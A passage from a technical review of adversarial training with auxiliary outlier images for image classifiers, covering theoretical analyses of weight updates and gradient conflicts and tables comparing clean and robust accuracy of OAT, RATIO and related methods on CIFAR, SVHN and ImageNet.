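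**Theorem 2: the weight update.** Let $\bar z$ be the attacked features. The gradient with respect to weight $w_k$ is $\bar z_k(\sigma(w \cdot \bar z) - \tfrac12)$. Lee and colleagues assume that the attack saturates the classifier, so its output is near 1 when $q = +1$ and near 0 when $q = -1$. Then $\sigma(w \cdot \bar z) - \tfrac12 \approx q/2$, and because $q^2 = 1$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}\Big] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[q \bar z_k] = \tfrac12(\eta + s), \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}\Big] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[q z_1] = 0.$$

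Gradient descent lowers the non-robust weights and leaves the robust weight alone.

Theorem 3 covers the case of a positive robust weight, $w_1 > 0$, which a robust classifier needs and learns from the in-distribution data. The attack on an outlier then also moves the robust feature, by $sq$, and the expected gradient on $w_1$ becomes $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[q(z_1 + sq)] = s/2$. The outlier term therefore also shrinks the robust weight, though more slowly than the other weights.

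### One gradient step in numbers

Let $\eta = 0.4$, $s = 0.6$, $d = 100$ and $u = 0.25$. Suppose training has reached a robust weight of 4 and non-robust weights of 0.1 each. The expected gradients from the outlier term are 0.3 on the robust weight and 0.5 on each non-robust weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on outliers alone gives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robust weight | 4.00 | 3.97 |
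| Each non-robust weight | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Mean clean logit for $y = +1$ | 8.00 | 5.97 |
| Mean attacked logit for $y = +1$ | −0.40 | 0.59 |
| Robust accuracy | 39% | 70% |

The attacked logits are for an attacker who can also lower every feature of an in-distribution image by 0.6. The robust feature then averages 0.4 and each non-robust feature −0.2, so the first attacked logit is $4 \times 0.4 - 100 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = -0.4$. Halving the non-robust weights raises the attacked logit by 1.0, far more than the 0.012 lost from the smaller robust weight. The clean logit drops by about a quarter, but clean accuracy stays close to 100%.

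The harm can outweigh the benefit when the robust weight is small. A linear classifier's accuracy depends on the ratios between its weights, not their overall size. The ratio of $w_1$ to a non-robust weight rises only if it already exceeds $s/(\eta+s)$, which is 0.6 in this example. A classifier with $w_1 = 0.05$ and non-robust weights of 0.1 starts with a ratio of 0.5. The same step reduces the weights to 0.02 and 0.05 and the ratio to 0.4, so the classifier relies less on the robust feature relative to the others. The in-distribution loss has to restore the robust weight, so Lee and colleagues stress the balance between the two losses.

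### What the theorems leave open

Removing non-robust features helps under attack only if the attack can reverse them, which in this model requires $s > \eta$. With $\eta = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, the gradients would be 0.75 and 0.25, which favor the robust feature even more strongly. But the non-robust features would still point to the correct class on average after an attack, so removing them would lower robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that $\eta$ is large, because networks are so confident about adversarial examples. If so, the theorems would still hold, but they would not imply that removing non-robust features improves robust accuracy.

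The saturation assumption also fails for some values. With the original weights of $1/d$ and the values in the example, an attacked outlier has a logit of about 1.0 and an output of 0.73. The gradient on each non-robust weight is then 0.23 instead of 0.5. Its sign is unchanged, so the effect is weaker but not reversed.

A larger gap is that the theorems don't show what outliers add to adversarial training. They start from a vulnerable classifier, but Tsipras and colleagues showed that adversarial training on in-distribution data already lowers the non-robust weights. The usual reason for adding outliers is that labelled images are scarce, but the theorems average over whole distributions instead of a finite training set, so they don't model this scarcity. They also don't derive the robust accuracy that joint training reaches.

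The feature extractor is also fixed, whereas a real network learns its features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) studied adversarial training with learned features, using a small network that compresses 100 inputs into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. Thirty inputs had a large amplitude (6.0) and served as robust features, while the other 70 had a small one (0.2). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. This supports the idea that adversarial training discards non-robust features, but the task was reconstruction and involved no outliers. The separation between robust and non-robust inputs was also extreme, since the attack radius was roughly five times the largest value a non-robust input could take.

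The assumption of shared features has only indirect support. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes attacks that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not directly use them. Removing shared features would not necessarily stop the bugs. When Lee and colleagues raised the outlier weight from 1 to 5, accuracy under PGD-20 rose by 2.0 points, but accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, fell by 1.4. They infer that outliers contain few of the features that the Carlini–Wagner attack exploits. This is plausible, but they did not measure those features directly.

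### Two explanations from RATIO

Augustin and colleagues give two reasons why RATIO can raise robust accuracy. The first, which resembles the shared-feature account, is that attacking the outliers stops spurious features from changing the classifier's confidence, and this stability carries over to in-distribution images. As evidence, they point out that ACET achieves some robust accuracy without attacking in-distribution images, whereas plain outlier exposure achieves none.

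That comparison is also relevant to the Gaussian model, which predicts a gradient of $\eta/2$ on the non-robust weights even for clean outliers ($s = 0$). If clean outliers have so little effect in practice, $\eta$ may be small compared with $s$ for photographs, contrary to what Lee and colleagues suggest. The two networks also differed in depth, so the comparison is not well controlled.

The second reason is that extra images reduce overfitting. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep the same label for a truck throughout the allowed set, and the outlier term teaches it to keep a uniform prediction for an outlier. Both teach the network to give a constant output near each image, so outliers could act like more training data. Augustin and colleagues observed that RATIO was most robust at the end of training, unlike adversarial training alone.

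Avoiding late overfitting cannot explain all the gains from outliers. Lee and colleagues compared the best robust accuracy each model reached after the first cut in the learning rate, and OAT-A still scored higher. But outliers might also reduce overfitting before that point. In a separate experiment without attacks, Lee and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. An ordinary network memorised every training image, while a network trained with outliers kept a high training error. This shows that the outlier term limits memorisation, whether or not the images share non-robust features.

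An experiment could test whether shared features or just the number of outlier images explains the gains in robust accuracy. Experimenters would take an adversarially trained network that has seen no outliers and compute perturbations that raise its confidence on images from several outlier sets. They would then add those perturbations to in-distribution images and count how many predictions change. If the shared-feature account is right, training on the sets whose perturbations change the most predictions should give the largest gains. If only the number of images matters, that count should not predict the gain once every set has the same size and attack settings.

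Another test would keep the outliers and their attacks but replace the uniform label with a stability penalty. An equally large gain would favour the second explanation from Augustin and colleagues, which requires constant predictions but not uniform ones. Lee and colleagues leave measuring the degree of sharing to future work. For now the evidence is weaker. For example, RATIO's gain is much smaller on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Augustin and colleagues attribute this difference to web photographs lacking the structure of house numbers, which makes the outliers too easy to distinguish from the SVHN images.

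### Limited capacity

An outlier term gives the network a second task. If the network is already too small to fit attacked in-distribution images, it may have to give up some accuracy on them to fit the outliers. *BootOOD* (2025) similarly argues that having to accommodate a wide variety of outliers can lower a classifier's clean accuracy on its own classes.

Recent measurements show that larger models tend to be more robust, but none of them isolates an outlier term:

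- *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average attack success rate by about 13 points. Its average covers random perturbations, masks and common image corruptions, which are weaker than a worst-case gradient attack.
- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studied a synthetic task in which a model learns from examples in its input. The number of extra examples needed under attack grew with the square of the radius, and it grew more slowly in larger models.
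- *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the robust models lost 4.8 to 7.8 points of clean accuracy, so robustness has a cost even at equal capacity.

Results with outliers do not show a simple effect of network size. Lee and colleagues saw gains in robust accuracy with a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, while Lyons Keenan and colleagues saw a slight loss with the much smaller ResNet18. This difference fits the capacity argument, but Lee and colleagues also saw gains with ResNet18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

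Lee and colleagues came closer to testing a network's limits by training it to classify ten dog breeds at 64 × 64 pixels, a resolution that loses much of the detail distinguishing the breeds. Adding ImageNet outliers to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 16.2% to 22.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 53.6% to 48.2%. In training without attacks, outliers gave no benefit on the full set of small images but raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.2% at 160 × 160 pixels. Lee and colleagues conclude that outliers help with overfitting but not with underfitting. The claim that limited capacity turns a gain in robust accuracy into a loss remains a conjecture. Testing it would require training networks of several widths with and without the same outliers.

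### Conflicting gradients

Let $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ be the gradients of the in-distribution and outlier losses with respect to the weights. In a small step with learning rate $\tau$, the outlier term changes the in-distribution loss by approximately

$$-\tau \lambda \, g_{\text{in}} \cdot g_{\text{out}}.$$

If the inner product is negative, the outlier term raises the in-distribution loss. In the worked example above, the two gradients have the same sign on the non-robust weights, because lowering those weights reduces both losses. They have opposite signs on the robust weight, because raising it reduces the attacked in-distribution loss but increases the outlier loss.

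Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measured a related conflict between clean and attacked losses on in-distribution images. Their measure is

$$\mu = \|g_c\|_2\, \|g_a\|_2\, \big(1 - \cos(g_c, g_a)\big),$$

where $g_c$ is the clean gradient and $g_a$ the attacked one. They proved an upper bound on $\mu$ that grows with the square of the radius. In a simple classifier for two handwritten digits, $\mu$ grew almost as the bound predicts, while clean and robust accuracy both fell. They also found the conflict on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a method that adjusts the gradients to reduce it gave a better trade-off.

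This measure also depends on the size of the gradients, so a high value doesn't prove that one loss undoes the progress of the other. Two perpendicular gradients of length 2 give $\mu = 4$, although neither opposes the other, while two exactly opposite gradients of length 1 give only $\mu = 2$.

A training term that opposes the clean gradient can still improve robust accuracy. *ExGrad* (2026) improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class ImageNet subset by subtracting part of the clean gradient from the training update. The full update still rarely pointed against the clean gradient, because the other gradients partly aligned with it.

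For outliers, conflicting gradients on the training batch could be a good sign, because a term that prevents memorisation will often oppose the gradient of the training loss. A test for harm should compute $g_{\text{in}}$ on attacked images held out from training and check whether its inner product with $g_{\text{out}}$ is negative. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that extreme loss weights disrupt joint learning, but they inferred this from detection scores and did not measure gradients. The claim that conflicting gradients explain losses of robust accuracy from an outlier term is therefore still a conjecture.

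An additional training signal can also do harm in distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher's predictions. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), supervision from a highly robust teacher can impair the features the student learns and fail to make it more robust. Uniform labels on outliers are a different signal, so this result may not apply to them.

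### Smaller margins between classes

The uniform label pushes an outlier's logits together, which Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call over-softening in *AOE* (unrelated to Chen and colleagues' objective of the same name). They prove that uniform labels never widen the difference between two class logits, and that suitably softened versions of the model's own predictions narrow the gap between the two highest logits less than uniform labels do. They also derive a bound suggesting that too much narrowing can make outliers harder to detect. Their results concern outliers, but logit differences on ordinary images might also shrink if the classes rely on the same features.

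A smaller logit margin is not necessarily easier to attack. Let $m(x)$ be the correct logit minus the highest wrong one. To a first approximation, an image survives an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $\epsilon$ if

$$m(x) > \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1.$$

An image is still classified correctly under attack if its margin is larger than the most the attack can reduce it. Suppose the margin is 4 and the attack can reduce it by up to 3, so the classification stays correct. If an outlier term halves both numbers, to 2 and 1.5, the classification still stays correct. If the term halves the margin but lowers the attack's maximum reduction only to 2.4, the attack can cause a misclassification.

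The logit margin alone is a poor guide to robustness. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that adversarially trained networks had smaller logit margins and lower clean accuracy. These networks can still be robust because their logits change less under attack.

The distance from an image to the decision boundary is a separate quantity, and adversarial training can make it larger than necessary. To counter this, Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a helper loss from earlier work. It trains the network on the image with a doubled perturbation, using the label that an ordinary network assigns to the image with the single perturbation. In the earlier work, this improved clean accuracy while robust accuracy stayed similar. Training on outliers with uniform labels provably contracts their logits, but the claim that this lowers robust accuracy on the ordinary classes is a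 conjecture. Measuring both sides of the inequality with and without the outlier term would test that conjecture.

### Outliers that resemble the classes

The Gaussian model assumes that the robust feature has mean zero for outliers. If a fraction $p$ of the supposed outliers are in-distribution images, the expected gradient on the robust weight rises from $s/2$ to $(p+s)/2$, because those images have a robust feature with mean $y$ and $q = y$. With $s = 0.6$ and $p = 0.1$, it rises from 0.30 to 0.35. Once $p$ exceeds $\eta$, which is 0.4 in the example, the outlier term lowers the robust weight faster than the non-robust weights.

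In-distribution images in the outlier set are a recognised problem in out-of-distribution detection. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a benchmark that deliberately mixes these images into the unlabelled outlier set.

True outliers can cause the same difficulty if the network represents them like one of the classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained a ResNet18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A detector based on the network's features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily. Training such a network with a uniform label on dogs would force it either to become less confident about cats or to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs. Those features could improve the classifier, but learning them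 would also take up capacity.

In the same paper, plain outlier exposure significantly lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 when the outliers came from TIN-597, a set of small ImageNet pictures. Augustin and colleagues saw no such loss with 80 Million Tiny Images, where clean accuracy was 96.4% with outlier exposure and 96.2% without. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also used TIN-597 and reported slightly lower robust accuracy at larger outlier weights. Outliers closer to the CIFAR-10 classes might explain both losses, but the studies also differ in network and training recipe. A controlled test would add known fractions of in-distribution images to one outlier set and measure robust accuracy at each fraction.

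## Measured effects when accuracy was the aim

The most direct way to judge an outlier term is to train the same network with and without it and attack both. Augustin and colleagues published eight such pairs for RATIO in 2020, and Lee and colleagues five for OAT-A in 2021. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose in all thirteen pairs, by 0.3 to 6.3 points, while clean accuracy rose in some and fell in others. These gains look less dependable after a 2026 comparison on a larger network, in which RATIO gained only half a point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100.

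### The original comparisons

Augustin and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet, and smaller ResNet18 networks on SVHN. They took outliers for Restricted ImageNet from the ImageNet classes it leaves out, and outliers for the other datasets from 80 Million Tiny Images. RATIO keeps the full batch of labelled images, so both networks in a CIFAR or SVHN pair train on those images equally often.

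Lee and colleagues used a wide 34-layer network on the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels. The ImageNet experiment had 9,894 training images and used the other 990 classes as outliers. Outliers make up half of each OAT-A batch, so in 80,000 steps on CIFAR-10 the OAT-A network trains on each labelled image about 102 times, compared with about 205 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues also added outliers to TRADES.

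AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with one that only queries the model's outputs, and an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Augustin and colleagues allowed 100 iterations and five restarts for each gradient-based attack, and 5,000 queries for the query-based attack. Each cell in the table below gives two percentages, the first for the network trained without outliers and the second for the network trained with them.

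| Method | Dataset | Training without outliers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATIO | CIFAR-10 | PGD, ℓ2 0.25 | 94.0 → 93.5 | 65.0 → 70.5 |
| RATIO | CIFAR-10 | PGD, ℓ2 0.5 | 90.8 → 91.1 | 70.4 → 73.3 |
| RATIO | CIFAR-100 | PGD, ℓ2 0.25 | 75.8 → 74.4 | 37.3 → 42.4 |
| RATIO | CIFAR-100 | PGD, ℓ2 0.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 43.2 → 45.6 |
| RATIO | SVHN | PGD, ℓ2 0.25 | 96.7 → 96.8 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
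| RATIO | SVHN | PGD, ℓ2 0.5 | 94.4 → 94.3 | 68.6 → 68.9 |
| RATIO | Restricted ImageNet | PGD, ℓ2 1.75 | 95.5 → 95.5 | 36.7 → 43.0 |
| RATIO | Restricted ImageNet | PGD, ℓ2 3.5 | 93.5 → 93.9 | 47.7 → 49.2 |
| OAT | CIFAR-10 | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5 → 86.6 | 48.3 → 50.0 |
| OAT | CIFAR-10 | TRADES, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 85.2 → 86.8 | 52.8 → 54.6 |
| OAT | CIFAR-100 | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.4 → 61.5 | 22.8 → 25.4 |
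| OAT | CIFAR-100 | TRADES, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 58.8 → 63.1 | 26.9 → 27.8 |
| OAT | Ten ImageNet classes | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 82.8 → 81.9 | 48.3 → 53.8 |

The RATIO rows give robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 (3.5 for Restricted ImageNet), regardless of the radius used in training. The OAT rows use the same ℓ∞ radius for training and testing. Robust accuracies therefore can't be compared between the two groups, but they can be compared within each pair. OAT's gains are larger under plain PGD than under AutoAttack.

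Some of the smaller changes may be unreliable. Augustin and colleagues describe testing on the full Restricted ImageNet test set, but every robust accuracy they report for it is a multiple of 1/512, so the attacks probably covered only 512 images. If so, the rise from 47.7% to 49.2% is a difference of eight images. Both groups also used test images to choose checkpoints, which probably makes the absolute figures slightly too high for models trained with and without outliers.

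### Where clean accuracy rose and fell

If changes below 0.2 points count as level, clean accuracy rose in four pairs, stayed level in four and fell in five. Adding outliers to TRADES raised it most, by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100. RATIO raised it by 0.3 and 0.5 points at the larger radius on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

Clean accuracy fell most, by about 1.5 points, for both RATIO networks on CIFAR-100. It also fell by 0.5 points for RATIO at the smaller radius on CIFAR-10, and by 0.9 points when Lee and colleagues added outliers to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and on the ImageNet classes. It stayed level in both SVHN comparisons, for RATIO at the smaller radius on Restricted ImageNet, and for PGD training with outliers on CIFAR-100.

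On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell with RATIO and rose with TRADES plus outliers, so the dataset alone does not determine whether clean accuracy rises or falls. The experiments differ in norm, network, training loss and whether outliers replace labelled images.

The uniform label by itself did little harm to clean accuracy with these outliers. When Augustin and colleagues trained without attacks, plain outlier exposure barely changed clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and raised it from 96.6% to 97.2% on Restricted ImageNet. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test five times on CIFAR-10, and average accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.2%. With only 2,500 labelled training images, it rose much more, from 65.4% to 72.5%.

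### A better trade-off or a different point on it

RATIO's results on CIFAR-10 are the clearest evidence that training on outliers does more than move a model along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With an in-distribution radius of 0.25, RATIO matched the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training at radius 0.5 (70.5% against 70.4%), and its clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

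The two baseline networks on each dataset also show roughly how robust accuracy trades off against clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, moving from the larger to the smaller training radius lowers robust accuracy by 1.7 points for every point of clean accuracy gained. A straight line between the two networks predicts 65.8% robust accuracy at 93.5% clean accuracy, well below RATIO's 70.5%. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding line predicts 38.9% for RATIO at the smaller radius, but RATIO reached 42.4%.

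At the larger radius on CIFAR-100, extending the line predicts 44.9%, and RATIO reached 45.6%. Training at a slightly larger radius without outliers might therefore have produced most of that 2.3-point gain. This is only an estimate, because two networks are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

Augustin and colleagues also compared RATIO with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using the same ResNet50 architecture and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. TRADES reached 86.2% clean and 68.8% robust accuracy with its published settings, and 90.9% and 71.0% with the hyperparameters they used for their other models. RATIO reached 91.1% and 73.3%, so its advantage holds against TRADES as well as plain PGD training.

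The evidence from OAT is mixed. Adding outliers to PGD training on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9, a ratio of about two to one. Zhang and colleagues obtained about the same ratio without outliers by raising the TRADES weight β from 1 to 2. Although their network and attack were different, the CIFAR-10 result alone is weak evidence that outliers improve the trade-off. The ratio was about six to one on the ImageNet classes, which is harder to explain as the ordinary trade-off between robust and clean accuracy.

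The TRADES pairs are more convincing because clean and robust accuracy both rose, whereas a move along a trade-off curve would have lowered one of them. However, the choice of adversarial training method affected robust accuracy more than the outliers did. On CIFAR-10, switching from PGD training to TRADES without outliers raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2.

Lee and colleagues also tested CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another and needs no extra data. Added to PGD training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 87.5% to 89.4% and robust accuracy from 48.3% to 49.1%. Training with outliers gave 0.9 points more robust accuracy than CutMix but 2.7 points less clean accuracy, so someone who cares about both could reasonably prefer CutMix here.

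### Attacks larger than those used in training

RATIO's advantage grows when the test attack is stronger than the attack on in-distribution images during training. The CIFAR-10 networks show this clearly:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, ℓ2 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 20.8% | 14.3% |
| RATIO, ℓ2 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 34.2% | 29.2% |
| No outliers, ℓ2 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 38.2% | 30.6% |
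| RATIO, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 44.1% | 37.7% |

With a training radius of 0.5, adding outliers raises robust accuracy by 2.9 points at that radius, 5.9 points at twice that radius and 7.1 points under the ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ∞ attack is demanding for these networks because changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the training radius. RATIO's 37.7% under the ℓ∞ attack is still far below the 48.3% that Lee and colleagues got from ordinary adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks.

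A likely reason for the larger gains is that RATIO attacks outliers with a radius of 1.0, so it trains on larger perturbations than its baseline does. Doubling the in-distribution radius from 0.25 to 0.5 without outliers also helps against large attacks, but it lowers clean accuracy more. It raised robust accuracy at radius 1.0 by 17.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points. Adding outliers while keeping the in-distribution radius at 0.25 raised robust accuracy at radius 1.0 by 13.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points.

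However, outliers did not fully replace the larger in-distribution radius. RATIO trained at a radius of 0.25 matched ordinary adversarial training at 0.5 when the test radius was 0.5, but was four points behind when it was 1.0. Augustin and colleagues did not include a baseline trained with an in-distribution radius of 1.0, which would show more directly how much of the benefit comes from the outliers.

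The other datasets mostly follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-100 with a training radius of 0.5, outliers raised robust accuracy from 19.1% to 23.9% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, and from 13.7% to 18.5% under the ℓ∞ attack. On Restricted ImageNet with a training radius of 3.5, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack rose from 10.5% to 17.6%. SVHN is the exception, with gains of only about 0.7 points on both tests at the larger training radius.

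### Removing attacks from RATIO

RATIO without any attacks is plain outlier exposure, which left no robustness on CIFAR-10 and almost none on the other datasets. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, robust accuracy was 0.01% on CIFAR-100 and 0.3% on SVHN.

ACET, which attacks only the outliers, reached 52% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 28.8% on SVHN and 6.3% on Restricted ImageNet at a radius of 3.5. For Restricted ImageNet, Augustin and colleagues used only ten attack steps on each outlier to save compute, which may have contributed to the low figure.

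Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks labelled images, improved robustness more efficiently than ACET. On CIFAR-10, ACET and adversarial training at radius 0.25 had almost the same clean accuracy (94.1% and 94.0%), but adversarial training had about 12 points more robust accuracy. ACET's smaller network may explain part of the difference. On Restricted ImageNet, where both methods used a ResNet50, adversarial training at radius 1.75 reached 36.7% robust accuracy, compared with 6.3% for ACET.

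Neither group reports the intermediate case of adversarial training on labelled images with clean outliers. Without it, one cannot tell how much of the gain depends on attacking the outliers, which accounts for most of RATIO's extra compute.

### A matched test on a larger network

Matched tests after 2021 are scarce. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, include one because they use RATIO as a baseline for a method that both classifies and generates images. Their network is a WRN-34-10, the same wide 34-layer type that Lee and colleagues used, with about 46 million parameters. They trained with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and tested at the same radius with AutoAttack. Their results are shown next to the original ones, again without and then with outliers:

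| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 (2020) | 90.79% → 91.08% | 70.42% → 73.27% | +2.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 (2026) | 92.43% → 92.23% | 75.73% → 76.25% | +0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 (2020) | 70.60% → 69.17% | 43.23% → 45.55% | +2.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 (2026) | 72.16% → 71.58% | 47.78% → 47.74% | −0.04 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 shrank to about a fifth of its original size, and the gain on CIFAR-100 disappeared. Clean accuracy fell slightly on both datasets. On both, the newer network trained without outliers had higher clean and robust accuracy than the original RATIO network, so improving the baseline helped more than the outlier term had.

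One possible explanation is that outliers help mainly by limiting overfitting. The CIFAR-100 baseline trained for 300 epochs with a gradually falling learning rate, ten attack steps and a running average of the weights. If this training already limits overfitting, outliers would add less. But the larger network could also be responsible, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

This replication is only partly independent, because Yin and colleagues took their CIFAR-10 baseline from RATIO's code release and based their CIFAR-100 training on the same implementation. They report no run-to-run variation for these networks, so a difference of half a point could be noise. Like the 2020 and 2021 experiments, the comparison uses convolutional networks and images, which makes it weak evidence about vision transformers, text or audio.

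### Energy-based training on ImageNet

The method that Yin and colleagues propose, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), also uses outlier images, but with a different loss. It treats the classifier as an energy-based model, which assigns each image $x$ a number called its energy. With class logits $z_k$, the energy is

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

DAT aims to give real images of the ordinary classes low energy and other images high energy. It starts from an outlier and repeatedly changes it to raise the logit of a randomly chosen class, with no limit on the total distance. The loss on the resulting image is

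$$-\ln\big(1-\sigma(-E(x))\big) = \ln\Big(1+\sum_k e^{z_k}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A second term rewards low energy on real in-distribution images.

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy to an extra "none of these" class whose logit is fixed at zero, so DAT is more like ATOM, which adds an extra class, than RATIO, which uses a uniform label. Like ATOM, DAT can leave large differences between the ordinary classes' logits.

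Yin and colleagues start from an adversarially trained network and continue training with the new loss. For ImageNet, they took 300,000 outliers from Open Images, a large labelled photo collection, and excluded pictures whose labels overlap with ImageNet's classes. The table below compares the initial networks with the DAT networks that used the fewest steps to alter each outlier:

| Dataset and network | Test radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
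|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 92.43% → 91.92% | 75.73% → 75.75% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 72.16% → 65.76% | 47.78% → 45.94% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ2 3.0 | 64.91% → 61.31% | 39.96% → 39.96% |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | ℓ2 3.0 | 71.25% → 64.45% | 45.86% → 45.84% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.25% → 76.58% | 59.40% → 57.94% |

Clean accuracy fell in every case, by 0.5 to 6.8 points. Robust accuracy stayed almost the same in three cases and fell in two. WRN-50-4 and ConvNeXt-L have about 200 million parameters each, so these results give no evidence that large networks avoid the drop in clean accuracy.

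Altering the outliers for more steps improved the generated images but made the classifiers less accurate. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, raising the maximum number of steps from 15 to 30 lowered clean accuracy from 61.3% to 56.0% and robust accuracy from 40.0% to 37.1%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between features that help generate realistic images and features that help resist attacks.

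In Yin and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L results, robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 rises from 33.4% to 56.4% after DAT, but this gain comes from a change of norm rather than from the outliers. The initial network had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the second stage switched to ℓ2 attacks on the labelled images. When the second stage kept the ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 robust accuracy stayed at 33.4%.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of an outlier term. DAT also adds a loss on clean in-distribution images and a second stage of training, and Yin and colleagues chose its checkpoints by the quality of the generated images. Data augmentation also affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, applying the same strong augmentation to both losses gave 92.7% clean and 75.9% robust accuracy, slightly above the initial network. The small loss of clean accuracy in the table appears only when the generative loss uses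 milder augmentation.

### Stronger models without outliers

The absolute figures from 2020 and 2021 are now far below those of the best published models. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, the top CIFAR-10 entry at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 has 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy, compared with 86.8% and 54.6% for the best OAT network. The top entry uses a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. On CIFAR-100, the top entry, which uses 50 million synthetic images, has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy, compared with 63.1% and 27.8% for OAT.

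Energy-based training can also improve robustness without an outlier dataset. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on clean, attacked and self-generated images and reduce the energy differences between them. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 68.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, 10.8 points above the best adversarial training method in their comparison. That gain is much larger than the 1.7 or 1.8 points from OAT, although the experiment does not test an outlier term.

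Outliers might still help when added to one of these stronger training methods. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who added them to a leading method of the time that trained on pseudo-labelled images. They replaced a quarter of each batch with outliers, and robust accuracy still rose. They had expected outliers to become less useful as in-distribution data increased, and suggest that the outliers kept the network from memorising wrong pseudo-labels. If so, outliers may not help when training on synthetic images with accurate labels.

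## Choosing the auxiliary images and their labels

The outliers in the original OAT and RATIO comparisons came from 80 Million Tiny Images or from unused ImageNet classes. An engineer with a different classifier has to find another source and decide whether a uniform label makes the best use of the extra images. These choices depend on each other. The best outliers seem to be images that resemble the training set but contain none of its classes. If the images do contain those classes, class labels help much more than uniform labels, which can lower robust accuracy.

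### Which outliers help

Lee and colleagues trained the same networks with several outlier sets. For CIFAR-10 they tried house numbers from SVHN, cartoon characters from *The Simpsons* and photographs of fashion products. For their ten ImageNet classes they tried Places365, a collection of scenes, and VisDA-17, which shows objects without backgrounds. They tested these networks with 20-step PGD and Carlini–Wagner (CW) attacks:

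| Classes | Outliers | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 87.5% | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion products | 85.8% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.2% | 53.7% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Simpsons | 86.8% | 53.9% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 86.6% | 57.5% | 52.7% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | None | 82.8% | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | VisDA-17 | 82.5% | 55.3% | 53.8% |
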